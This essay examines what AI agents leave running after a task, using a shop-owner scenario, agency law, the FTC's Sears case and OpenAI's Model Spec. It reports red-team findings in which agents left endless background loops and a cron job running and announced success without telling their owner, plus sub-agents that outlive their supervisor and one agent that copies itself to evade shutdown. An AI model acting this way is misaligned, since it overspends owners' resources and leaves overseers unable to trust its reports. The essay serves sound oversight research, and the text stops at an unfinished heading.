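# Telling the Principal: Notice and Artifact Inventories as a Test of Supervised AI Agent Persistence

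## What does an AI agent leave behind when its task ends?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal someone has given it. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers in text, an agent can open files, run commands, send email, sign in to websites and start other programs. Developers and IT workers have adopted such tools quickly, according to Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026). The person or organisation the agent acts for is its principal, a term from the law of agency.

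An artifact is anything an AI agent creates or changes that remains after its task ends, such as a file, an account or a program that runs every hour. Persistence is the continued existence or operation of the agent or its artifacts after the task. Much persistence is harmless and wanted, as when an agent leaves behind a document that someone requested. The difficulty is with artifacts that keep acting and that the principal did not specifically request. One proposed test of whether persistence is supervised is whether the principal has been told about these artifacts.

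### Jobs, accounts and hooks

When a person closes the window where they were talking to an agent, the session ends and the model usually stops working on the request. But anything the agent has handed over to other software continues.

The simplest thing an agent can leave behind is a scheduled job, a program that runs at fixed times without anyone starting it. If a person asks an agent to back up a folder every night, the agent can add a line to the computer's scheduler (on many systems a program named cron, hence "cron job"). The scheduler then copies the folder each night without using the agent or the model. Some agent platforms have their own schedulers, which can start the agent again. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, a person can schedule a morning briefing for seven o'clock, and the agent will start a new session to write it. This kind of job is harder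 to predict than the folder copy because a model works out what to do each time.

An account sits on somebody else's computer, so deleting every file on the principal's own machine would not close it. Suppose an agent that has to reserve a hall registers at the hall's booking site and saves an access token, a string of characters that the site accepts in place of a password. The token is a credential, meaning something that proves to a service that its holder is allowed in, and anyone who has it can use it until it expires or someone cancels it. Agents collect many credentials. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester quoted by Krebs on Security, found that a badly configured OpenClaw installation could expose every credential the agent used, including the keys and tokens for other services.

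Misuse of a live credential can go unnoticed for weeks. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that attackers took an API key belonging to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and used it to spend $600,000 of free credits over three weeks. METR's staff missed it because they were used to heavy traffic on their accounts. A researcher, not an agent, had exposed the key by putting it on a server that turned out to be open to the internet. But an attacker could just as easily use a token that an agent left active at a booking site.

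A hook is an instruction that runs automatically when a certain event occurs. An agent asked to keep a letter template tidy might add a hook that reformats the document whenever someone saves it. The hook doesn't run between saves, so someone checking the list of running programs wouldn't see it.

These mechanisms are much older than AI. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare an agent's schedules, background tasks and project memory files to an operating system's autostart entries and daemons (programs that start by themselves or run unseen in the background). They compare its hooks to the table that determines what happens when a device interrupts the processor. All five of the widely used agents they examined had persistent memory. Three had full scheduled execution, while Codex CLI and Gemini CLI had it in part or only when switched on. In the command-line agents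 they tested, a background task's ID refers to a wrapper around the process, not the process itself, so the agent can report a task as stopped while the process is still running.

### Files that load at every session start

Memory files belong in the same category as hooks, although they look like notes. A language model retains nothing between sessions, so agent software keeps text files on disk and loads them into the model's context, the text it works from. OpenClaw loads a set of these files on every turn of a conversation. They contain the agent's persona, operating instructions and conventions for using tools, along with a profile of the user. The agent can edit all of them.

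Suppose that during a task on Tuesday the agent adds the line "always copy the supplier in on emails about prices" to the instructions in its memory file. On Thursday the principal asks for something unrelated that involves an email about prices. The software loads the file and the model reads the line as a standing order. The line has acted like a hook, because an event triggered an instruction without anyone calling for it. But an ordinary hook runs the same command every time, while the line works only by influencing a model, which may follow it, misread it or ignore it. Its effect is therefore less certain and harder to trace.

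By default, OpenClaw wakes the agent every 30 minutes and directs it to work through a checklist named HEARTBEAT.md. Anyone who adds a line to that checklist, including the agent, has in effect created a scheduled job without using the scheduler.

### The shop owner's Saturday

Such leftovers can depend on one another. Suppose a shop owner with no technical training asks an agent on Monday to keep her stock spreadsheet updated with her supplier's prices until a sale ends on Friday. The agent opens an account at the supplier's site and saves an access token. It sets up an hourly job that uses the token to download the price list, stores the list in a cached file (a local copy kept for quick use) and writes the prices into the spreadsheet. Because she may open the spreadsheet between runs, the agent also adds a hook that copies in the cached prices whenever the spreadsheet opens.

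All of this is sensible work. The prices match all week, the sale ends, and the shop owner closes the window. On Saturday the hourly job, the account with its token, the hook and the cached file are all still there. Her request included the words "until Friday", but the agent didn't set an end date for anything it built.

That weekend she types in new prices, and within the hour the job overwrites them. Suppose a nephew who knows computers finds the job and deletes it. The hook is still there, and each time she opens the spreadsheet it copies in prices from a cached file that nothing updates any more. In November she may still be looking at prices from the last hour before the job was deleted. The token also still gives access to an account in her shop's name. The cached file does nothing by itself, but it supplies the stale prices that the hook copies.

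### Two endless loops and a polling job

Researchers have observed agents leaving such things behind. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents in February 2026, each on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on a rented server that ran day and night. The agents had storage that persisted between sessions, email accounts, and access to Discord, a chat service. They could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them, a practice called red-teaming. The principal is the agent's owner, who configures it and has administrative control. The study calls anyone else who talks to the agent a non-owner.

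The study's fourth case followed a false alarm. Two agents, Ash and Flux, seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop, and a non-owner made four attempts through Discord.

In the first case, the non-owner asked Ash to look for recently modified files and to keep checking until there were no new changes. Ash found one modified file, waited about three minutes, declared the file system stable and stopped.

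The second request was designed to trap Ash in a loop. Ash was to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that same file for signs that it had gone stale, so every check would change the file. Ash did not get caught in a loop itself. It wrote two background scripts, one to monitor the file and one to update it, and announced "Setup Complete!" Both scripts looped with no condition for stopping. When the non-owner asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later. But it left the two loops running and offered to build a version that would scale better.

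In the third attempt, Ash was supposed to compare notes with Flux, but Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly for comparison. After about six minutes, Flux realized its mistake and ended the exchange.

In the fourth attempt, the non-owner told both agents to act as relays, each replying to the other's posts with its thoughts and another question. They did this for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that language models process. They also designed a coordination protocol and wrote it up as a skill, a reusable set of instructions. Flux created a cron job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

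Two of the four conversations left something running on the owner's server with no end date. Shapira and colleagues observe that in both, the agent reported success and moved on. Its "Setup Complete!" message was, in a way, notice of the loops, but the agent sent it to a non-owner and didn't indicate that the scripts would never stop. The owner shared the Discord server and might have read the message there, but that is weak notice. In another case in the same study, two agents kept a growing memory file about a non-owner who had asked them to remember every conversation. Shapira and colleagues note that the agent created this storage burden without notifying the owner.

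Two out of four should not be read as a failure rate, because the researchers chose and escalated their requests to produce loops. In a web version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues state that they meant to establish that vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate how often they occur, and one clear counterexample is enough for that. The setting was also unusually permissive. OpenClaw's security recommendations warn against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly, and the study gave its agents unrestricted use of commands, which is not the default. Ash and Flux both ran on Kimi K2.5, so this case provides no evidence about the study's agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

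Some evidence in the study points the other way. The agents rarely set up cron jobs unless their owner told them to, and mostly came back for detailed instructions. A fault may partly explain this, since scheduled jobs often failed to run until an upgrade on 10 February, but the study observed no increase in initiative afterwards. It also reports that all four attempts consumed disproportionate resources, which is hard to reconcile with the first attempt ending cleanly after a few minutes. A request to monitor a file does invite a standing process. Ash's mistake was to build one with no end and not tell the owner.

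The part about strangers applies poorly to the shop owner if she alone can message her agent. The endless scripts are still relevant to her, because they didn't depend on who made the request. An agent can satisfy an open-ended instruction by leaving a process running, and the person who gave the instruction may take the cheerful reply to mean that the work has ended.

### A template deployed again and again

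Anything an agent leaves on a rented cloud server also costs money. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a participant's account of one such bill. In May 2026, an account that presented itself as an AI agent asked to join DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise the techniques that run the internet's backbone. The agent wrote that its user wanted an index of the network by the following week, when the user's key for the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) would expire. The volunteers pointed it to the registration guide. About a day later, its operator shut it down and then reported an AWS bill of $6,531.30.

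Logan Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, has examined the sourcing of this story. The operator blamed repeated deployments of one CloudFormation template, a file that describes cloud resources for AWS to build. Each new deployment duplicated the template's servers, load balancers and functions. The operator also said AWS later cut the charge to $1,894. Outsiders cannot check any of this, because the original request requires a sign-in and the public mailing-list archive lacks the operator's message. The only sources are Lan Tian's post and the operator's own statements, and the post gives the bill as both $6,531.30 and $6,531.10.

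The case shows how an operator can learn of artifacts, though it is not a pure example of persistence because the agent was still working while the duplicates piled up. By Lan Tian's account, several charges on the operator's credit card finally drew attention. A card charge appears after the money is spent, and it shows the amount but doesn't list the machines. It is unknown whether the operator had set up a spending alert, but even a working alert would have been slow because, as Kelly points out, AWS updates its budget information at most three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. The key's expiry date would also have helped little. An expired key can't start new servers, but the servers it already started keep running, and AWS keeps charging for them.

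### The notice rule

The proposal for such cases is that an artifact may outlast the task that produced it only if the principal has received notice, meaning a message that the artifact exists or is about to be created.

Suppose the agent's last message to the shop owner on Friday reads, "Your prices are up to date and the sale is over." The message mentions none of the four leftovers, so under the notice rule the agent must remove them all. It has to delete the hourly job, the hook and the cached file. It also has to sign in to the supplier's site to cancel the token and close the account, and it must do this before it discards the token.

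If the message mentions only the hourly job, the job may stay but the other three artifacts must be removed. Without its token, the job will try to connect to the supplier every hour and fail. Notice therefore has to cover the things an artifact depends on as well, and the natural way to do that is a manifest, a structured list of everything the agent declares for one task.

If the message names all four artifacts, all four may stay, including the job the shop owner wanted only until Friday. The rule requires that she be told, not that she approve. It is unclear whether a line such as "OAuth token retained, read scope" would inform her, which depends on how much awareness the rule requires.

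The rule applies equally to the cached file and the hourly job, although the file is inert and the job overwrites her prices. Taken literally, it would require the agent to notify her of every file it leaves on the disk, however trivial.

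## When has the principal been told?

The shop owner might count as told about the hourly job when a log lists it, when the agent sends her a message about it, when she sees the message, when she understands it, or when she agrees to the job. Almost everything an agent builds could outlast its task if a log entry were enough notice, but very little could if the owner had to agree.

### From a log entry to an approval

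Suppose the agent's closing message on Friday is fuller: "The sale is over. Prices will keep updating every hour. OAuth token retained, read scope." A collapsed panel below it, marked "Details", lists the hook in the spreadsheet. The cached file appears only in the agent's log of every command it ran, which is in a folder the shop owner has never opened. She reads the message and closes the window without opening the panel.

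If a record the principal could have looked up counts as telling her, all four leftovers may stay, because the log covers each of them. But she could use the log only if she knew it existed and could read a scheduler command. If the agent must send a notice, the cached file must be removed, but the hook may stay because the folded panel that mentioned it was part of a message that reached her. If she must also have seen the notice, the hook must be removed too.

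If she must have understood what she was told, the account and its token also fail. OAuth is a common standard for issuing access tokens, and "read scope" means that the token can fetch data but not change it. A shop owner with no technical training has no reason to know either term. Only the hourly job could still pass, and that is doubtful because she may not realise that "keep updating" means overwriting the prices she types in herself. If the rule requires approval, every item fails, because she closed the window without replying.

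Each level is stronger than the one below it only if it includes all the lower levels. People click "I agree" under texts they haven't read, so a rule that requires only approval can leave a person less informed than a rule that requires them to have seen a notice. Software can record precisely that a message was sent or that someone pressed a button. It can record roughly whether text appeared on a screen, but it can't directly record whether the reader understood it.

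### Before, after or on request

Notice before creation would have reached the shop owner on Monday, when she could still refuse and there was nothing to clean up. It might also have reminded her or the agent to set the job to end on Friday. But agents plan as they go, and this one added the hook only because she might open the spreadsheet between runs, so it may not have had a complete list when it began. It would have had to interrupt her for each new artifact, and by Friday she could have forgotten what she read on Monday.

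At the end of the task, the agent can give the principal one complete list of the artifacts, just before they become leftovers. By then the job has been running for a week, so the list comes too late to prevent any harm it did in that time. The agent also has to send the list while the session is still open, so that it can remove whatever she rejects. If she has already closed the window and doesn't reply, the artifacts stay by default under the notice rule and are removed under a rule that requires approval.

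Notice on request is little more than a record that is easier to read. It would help on Saturday, when her new prices vanish and she asks why. But she asks only because something visibly went wrong, and she would have no reason to ask about an unused token. A new session could also answer her only if the software had kept a record of Monday's work.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, make a similar distinction about explanations. They want agents to explain themselves before acting, so that the user can prevent a mistake, and after a mistake, so that the user can reverse it. A rule could require advance notice of artifacts that are hard to undo and a list of the rest at the end of the task.

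### What a human agent must disclose

The law of agency has long dealt with people who know more than those they act for. Its standard American summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which courts often cite although it isn't legislation. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so an AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense and owes nobody a duty.

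Desai and Riedl therefore advise against applying agency law to AI agents directly, and instead treat it as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. Kolt (2026) also uses agency law to identify problems, including information asymmetry, where the agent knows things the principal does not. He warns that monitoring, a conventional remedy, may not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

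Under section 8.11 of the Restatement, a human agent has a duty to tell the principal material facts. LibreTexts' *Duties of Agents and Principals*, a textbook summary, lists this duty separately from the duty to keep proper records of the principal's money and property. An assistant who kept perfect books but told his employer nothing would have met only the duty to keep records. By analogy, the AI agent's log would not count as telling the shop owner anything.

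The word "material" also helps exclude trivial files. Section 8.06 of the Restatement requires an agent seeking consent to disclose facts that "would reasonably affect the principal's judgment". The hourly job and the token easily meet that test. The cached file would not matter by itself, but it does once a hook copies prices from it, so the agent has to judge each artifact together with whatever depends on it.

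Section 8.06 covers a principal's consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as an agent's use of the principal's property for its own purposes. Its conditions would still suit a rule about artifacts. The agent must act in good faith and disclose the material facts, and the consent must cover a specific act or a type of act that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. "You may keep temporary files in this folder" would probably qualify, but "do whatever you need" is probably too broad. The agent need not disclose facts that the principal has shown she does not wish to know. A drafter who copied that exception would have to decide whether a "don't notify me" setting shows this.

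Agency law is stricter than the notice rule on one point. Under section 3.09, an agent's authority ends when the agent should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree to the action. Section 8.09 requires agents to act only within their authority. The shop owner had asked for updates until Friday. A human assistant who told her on Friday that he would keep changing her prices would still need her to agree again, but the notice rule would let the hourly job continue once she had heard about it.

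### The agent's knowledge and the principal's

Agency law also contains a doctrine, imputation, that could defeat the notice rule entirely. Section 5.03 attributes to a principal what her agent knows. The American Law Institute quotes a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, applying the section to any fact that the agent "knows or has reason to know" and that is material to the agent's duties. If a supplier tells a shop's buyer that prices will rise on Monday, the shop can't later claim that nobody told the owner. Without such a rule, people could avoid inconvenient knowledge by sending someone else to receive it.

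This gives an absurd result when applied to artifacts. The AI agent knows about the hourly job because it created the job. If its knowledge counted as the shop owner's, she would have been "told" of every artifact as soon as the agent created it, and the notice rule would never remove anything. The phrase "has reason to know" extends this result even to artifacts that the agent created and then lost track of.

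Strictly, the doctrine of imputation doesn't apply here. The AI agent is not a legal agent, and as DeMott (2003) explains in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, imputation settles rights between the principal and third parties. It doesn't decide whether the agent has kept the principal informed. But third parties may well invoke a notice rule. If the hourly job burdened the supplier's site for months, the supplier might argue that the shop knew about it all along.

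The doctrine has an exception, in section 5.04, for agents who work against their principals. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) describes it as covering knowledge that the agent acquires in a course of conduct entirely adverse to the principal. That might apply to an agent that an attacker had hijacked to open accounts for himself. It would not apply to the hourly job, which the agent set up in an honest attempt to do what the shop owner asked. Most leftovers are like the hourly job, so the exception covers too few cases to fix the rule.

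Ratification is a better model. A principal ratifies an unauthorized act done in her name when she adopts it afterward, and section 4.06 makes this depend on her knowledge of the material facts. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". It would make little sense to count knowledge that only the agent has, because the question is whether the principal herself has accepted what the agent did.

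A North Carolina jury instruction from the UNC School of Government sets a more forgiving standard. The principal need not make even a reasonable inquiry, but jurors may find that she knew a fact if a person of ordinary intelligence would have inferred it. She can also ratify by conduct or silence that shows an intent to accept. On Saturday, a person of ordinary intelligence who saw the prices she had typed change within the hour would infer that something was still updating the spreadsheet, but not that a live token to the supplier's site existed. If the shop owner left things as they were, she might be accepting the job but not the token.

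A drafter could therefore write: "An artifact may remain only if the principal actually knows that it exists and what it can do. Knowledge held only by an agent or recorded only in a log does not count." Requiring actual knowledge often tempts people to avoid finding out, because ignorance protects them from liability. The temptation is weaker here, because a shop owner who ignores the notice loses the artifact. It is still difficult to prove what she knew.

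### The seventy-fifth line

Software makers have tried to rely on notices that hardly anyone would see. In 2009 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, brought a case against Sears, *In the Matter of Sears Holdings Management Corporation*. Sears had invited visitors to its shopping sites to join an online community and, according to the FTC, paid them $10 to take part. It asked them to download "research" software that would confidentially track their "online browsing". According to the FTC's guidance for businesses, *Someone to Watch Over Me?*, the software would monitor nearly all internet behaviour on the computer. MediaPost, citing the complaint, reports that the programme ran from April 2007 to January 2008 and that members had to keep the software for at least a month to be paid.

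Sears fully described the tracking in a long licence agreement at the end of a registration process with several steps. The notice began on the 75th line, according to Research Live's *FTC raps Sears over website tracking software*. The FTC charged that disclosing the tracking this way was deceptive. A commentary published by Mondaq called it striking that the agency had acted against a company that had fully disclosed what it was doing.

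By the levels set out above, Sears had supplied a record and sent a notice, and the FTC did not accept that as enough. The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the question, and the proposed agreement contained no finding of wrongdoing, according to the Mondaq commentary. The case shows what a regulator was willing to charge when the short description users saw was itself misleading. An agent that fails to mention a cached file is in a different position, but a closing message such as "Your prices are up to date and the sale is over" is closer to the Sears case, because it is true but leaves the reader with the wrong idea.

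The remedy is more useful to a drafter than the charge. The FTC voted four to none to approve a final order that required Sears to destroy the data it had collected. Before installation of any future tracking software, Sears also had to disclose, clearly and prominently and apart from any licence agreement, what the software would monitor, record or transmit and whether any third party would use the data. According to *FTC approves Sears Holdings Management Corporation petition*, the agency later agreed to reopen and modify the order at the company's request.

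The FTC thus dealt with timing and placement as well as wording. An equivalent notice would reach the shop owner in a separate message on Monday, before the agent set up the job. It would tell her that a program will change prices in her spreadsheet every hour and keep access to an account in her name.

### Which principal?

So far the shop owner has been the user, the account holder and the employer. Suppose she hires an assistant, who runs the agent on the shop's laptop with her account. The agent tells him about the hourly job, and he understands and approves. When he leaves in August, the job is still running and nobody else at the shop knows about it.

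A shop assistant, unlike the software, is an agent in the legal sense, so what he learns in his job counts as the shop's knowledge in its dealings with third parties, even if he never mentions it to anyone. Telling him alone would therefore satisfy, on paper, a rule requiring that "the principal" be told, so the drafter has to say which person must know. The user understands what an artifact is for, the account owner pays for it and can cancel its credentials, and the employer answers for the consequences. Who gets notice could depend on the artifact, so that the assistant is told about a hook in his own spreadsheet and the account owner is told about anything that holds a credential or can spend money. Telling whoever is in the conversation is not enough, as the non-owner requests in *Agents of Chaos* showed.

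In an organisation, there may be no identifiable person to notify. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes how an organisation can fail to trace an agent to an accountable person. The agent may act through a service account that several people share or that nobody owns. It may serve many users without recording whose task it is doing, or the organisation's identity system may not connect agents to people. The framework recommends giving each agent a persistent ID linked to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour. Reid and colleagues consider the technology for this mature, so the problem is mostly that organisations aren't using it.

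### Work passed from agent to agent

An AI agent can also receive its instructions from another AI agent. Coding tools already start "worker" agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in several industries and found that other systems of deliberately connected agents were still rare in mid-2026. If a worker leaves a scheduled job behind and reports it to the agent that assigned the work, has the principal been told?

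Reid and colleagues define a principal as a human or an organisation, so an AI agent cannot be one, even when it assigns the work. Agency law supports a similar view. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent only if it has authority to do so, and it is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. The subagent is also an agent of the principal. By analogy, a worker agent's duty is to inform the principal, and reporting to the agent in between is only a step towards doing so.

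When a principal's instructions pass through several agents, both the limits on those instructions and the reports back to the principal can get lost. Reid and colleagues describe the "confused deputy", in which an agent without permission for an action asks an agent that has it, and the second agent complies because it assumes the request is authorized. Language models are prone to this because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind an instruction. For example, the shop owner's agent might not be allowed to open accounts, but could ask a bookkeeping agent to open one. The bookkeeping agent would then report the new account to the agent that asked, and the owner would not be told.

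They propose narrowing authority at each step, so that a worker gets only the permissions its task needs, and checking authority again at every privileged action. An agent should not treat another agent's request as proof that the principal agreed. They illustrate the second remedy with a company that lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. Because the agent checked its limit only at the start, it closes a deal above the new limit. "Until Friday" is a similar limit. The agent would have to pass it on with the task, and whatever does the work would have to check the date each time it runs.

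Reid and colleagues also discuss sub-agents that outlive the agent that launched them. These sub-agents keep running, unseen and ungoverned, after someone shuts down the supervising agent. Reid and colleagues attribute this to a gap in how the organisation manages the identity and lifespan of its agents. They recommend that a supervising agent pass any shutdown signal on to its sub-agents, that each sub-agent have a time limit, and that the platform cap how many can run and how much they can consume. They offer these as a selection of possible controls and do not measure how often sub-agents are orphaned. They also describe a more extreme case on the open internet, in which an agent copies itself and evades shutdown, and they place it at the edge of what an organisation deploying agents can control.

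The three controls for orphaned sub-agents do not include notice, which may not work alone because a sub-agent normally reports to its supervisor. If the shop owner's nephew shuts down the main agent on Saturday, a sub-agent that checks prices may keep sending accurate hourly reports to a supervisor that no longer exists. A time limit set for Friday would have stopped it without anyone reading a message.

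## Which existing rules depend on notice, approval or registration?

None of the published rules closest to the notice rule lets an artifact stay merely because the principal knows about it. Most depend on whether a person authorized the action, and use notice to request permission or avoid surprises. Registration matters mainly in proposals for agent registers, which would list agents rather than artifacts. Among the published rules, OpenAI's are the most detailed.

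### OpenAI's agreed scope

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) show that the company added two rules for agents in September 2025, with the release of ChatGPT Agent. One confines the model to an agreed scope of autonomy, and under the other it should control and communicate side effects. The fullest wording is in the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). The most recent revision, on 29 October 2026, changed the standing of the side-effects rule.

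Under the 2025 text, the scope sets out which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (money, time, access to data) and when the model must stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to book an entire business trip to London through a saved travel account. Before booking, the model lists the flights, hotel and transfers, with a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours, and asks whether to go ahead.

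The shop owner's agent could have done the same on Monday: "I'll open an account at your supplier's site, check its prices every hour until Friday, and update your spreadsheet to match. On Friday I'll remove the program and close the account. Shall I start?" She could then have refused, or agreed to a plan that included her own deadline.

Under OpenAI's rule, if a task needs something beyond the scope, the model must notify the user and get approval, even when the extra step seems to be in the user's interest. The hook is such a step if the Monday message didn't cover it. The notice rule would have allowed the hook if the agent had mentioned it in one line on Friday, but OpenAI's rule would have required the user's approval before the agent added it.

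OpenAI's rule is weaker in another respect. It lets the agreement on scope be "explicit or implicit", so a product's design can set the scope, as when a programmer leaves an "auto-apply code" option on and the model edits files without asking each time. A company selling an agent that "keeps your spreadsheets in sync" could therefore argue that a shop owner accepted background jobs by using it, even though nobody had mentioned them to her. The requirement that both sides clearly understand the scope counters that argument, much as the FTC's charge against Sears countered the company's reliance on its licence agreement.

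OpenAI also wants the scope in a form that software can check. Its example, a record called ScopeOfAutonomy, has fields for the allowed tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and constraints on tools, plus a free-text field for details. For the shop owner, the latest time would be Friday evening. If the allowed tools left out the computer's scheduler, the platform could block the hourly job without relying on the model to remember the limit. But no field covers what the agent has built or will leave behind, so someone reading the record on Saturday would not learn that the hook exists. A developer could add such a field, since OpenAI offers the format only as an illustration.

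According to the same passage, a scope so narrow that the user must confirm trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". A rule requiring separate approval for every artifact an agent leaves behind, even a cached file, would create this risk. Approval for a whole type of artifact, which agency law allows, would avoid it.

### What the shutdown timer would stop

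The 2025 text required every scope to include a shutdown timer, after which the model stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. This is the closest provision to the shop owner's "until Friday", and it doesn't depend on notice. If she closes the window and never replies, the work is supposed to end.

The timer applies to the model's actions, but the hourly job runs without the model. On a literal reading, the job can therefore continue after the model stops on Friday as required. A job that starts a new agent session, such as OpenClaw's morning briefing, would have to stop.

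OpenAI requires models to respect the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, and a deadline for keeping prices updated is plainly meant to cover the program that updates them. According to thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the October 2026 revision adds a more specific rule that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. A scheduler entry that outlasts the deadline is a form of indirect action, but "getting around" suggests a purpose, and the shop owner's agent forgot to set an end date.

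The timer could even make cleanup harder. Once it expires, the agent has no authority to act until someone confirms a new scope, so it can't delete the job or close the supplier account. It has to remove each artifact before the deadline or build in an end date when it creates the artifact. Setting an end date is easy for a scheduled job and possible for many access tokens. It is harder for an account on somebody else's website, which usually stays open until someone closes it.

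### Sub-agents, credentials and memory files

The 2025 text prohibits hacking, deception, acquiring resources, spawning sub-agents and self-modification unless applicable instructions explicitly authorize them. If the shop owner's agent had started a sub-agent to watch the supplier's prices, telling her about it on Friday would not have made it permissible. But the authorization need not come from her. Developers, the companies that build products on OpenAI's models, also give instructions, and a developer could authorize sub-agents for every user of its product without any user knowing.

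A model that delegates work must make sure its sub-agents, and any sub-agents they start, keep to the same scope and obey later changes, including an order to stop. This rule would help with the orphaned sub-agents that Reid and colleagues describe only if a stop order still reached them.

It is less clear how these rules apply to the supplier account, because opening a free account might not count as acquiring resources. A separate rule allows models to accumulate credentials only as a means of following instructions, not as a goal in itself. The token served the agent's instructions from Monday to Friday but no longer does on Saturday. However, the rule is about what a model pursues, and an agent that forgot to cancel a token isn't pursuing credentials.

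OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source in a "chain of command", with OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. The model's own messages and the output of its tools have no authority by default, so a line that the agent wrote to itself in a memory file, such as "always copy the supplier in on emails about prices", should not bind it later. But a line's authority depends on the type of message it arrives in, which the application sets. If the agent software pastes the memory file into a developer message, the agent's note gains the developer's authority although no developer wrote it.

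OpenAI loosened this slightly in October 2025 to let models sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. It is also unclear whether editing such a file counts as "self-modification". On a strict reading, an agent would need explicit authorization for each change to its standing instructions, which would rule out much of what OpenClaw's agents ordinarily do with their memory files.

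### Controlling and communicating side effects

The side-effects rule looks most like a duty of notice. In the 2025 text, OpenAI asks models to tailor their actions narrowly and to avoid "bad surprises", which it defines as unexpected, lasting harm from actions the user might not have intended. New prices that vanish within the hour on Saturday fit this definition almost exactly. OpenAI's examples of side effects include spending money, sending email, deleting files, expanding permissions and delegating to a sub-agent. The supplier account and its token would probably count as expanded permissions. The hook and the hourly job don't directly match any of the examples, though the list isn't meant to be complete.

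In one illustration, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of old promotional email. The approved response is to show the user the list before unsubscribing, which gives advance notice, and to archive the messages instead of deleting them, which is easy to undo.

Still, the text covers control in much more detail than communication. It mentions documenting what the model did and how to reverse it only as one of several precautions a model may take before an irreversible action. OpenAI summarises the rule as a duty to "minimize and disclose irreversible actions". Every leftover in the shop owner's case is reversible, because someone who knows about it can delete it. An agent could therefore comply with the narrow version of the rule without ever mentioning the hook.

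OpenAI favours steps that the model can undo over steps that need further work from the user, which gives the agent a reason to clean up. On Friday the agent can cancel the token in a moment, but on Saturday the shop owner would have to find a supplier account she may not know she has and work out how to close it.

The October 2026 revision moved this rule from "root" level to "user" level. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's published list of changes, reports the move along with clearer guidance on authorization and on trade-offs between goals. Neither developers nor users can switch off a root rule, while a user-level rule is a default that someone can explicitly override. thezvi regrets the change but reports an assessment from the AI model Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

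The change may matter more for notice. A shop owner who is tired of messages can tell the model to stop reporting side effects, and the rule no longer applies. This resembles the exception in agency law for facts the principal has shown she does not want to know, and it is reasonable if she knows what she is giving up. But in the 2025 text developers could also override user-level defaults, and thezvi found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. If so, the company that built her spreadsheet product could turn the reports off without any decision on her part.

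Other parts of the revision encourage more openness. Thezvi describes a new section under which the model should support oversight, correction and shutdown, keep its actions legible, and flag signs that someone has compromised oversight. The model must also treat side effects as real even when the task looks like a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. That duty remains at root level. An hourly job that nobody can find is hard to reconcile with keeping actions legible, but none of these provisions requires the model to list what it leaves behind.

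OpenAI's announcement *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to understand intentions their instructions don't spell out. Under the revised Model Spec, a model may raise considerations that the user has overlooked, but it may not treat its guess about what she would decide as her decision. An agent therefore can't justify working past Friday by assuming that the shop owner would still want correct prices.

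*OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, describes two of the new examples that concern how long an instruction lasts. In one, a user asks the model to stop him ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model checks with him first and orders it if he confirms the exception. In the other, the model has standing permission to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but must still stop in certain circumstances involving the bank details. By the same reasoning, if the shop owner typed "thanks, keep my prices right" on Friday afternoon, the agent should ask whether she meant this to continue after the sale ends. The new version also keeps the London trip example, and Clubic reports that the model must never exceed the trip's budget or deadline, even for the user's benefit.

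All of this describes intended behaviour. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated text, so the shop owner could read the Model Spec and still not know whether her agent would follow it.

### Anthropic's constitution and Microsoft AI's draft code

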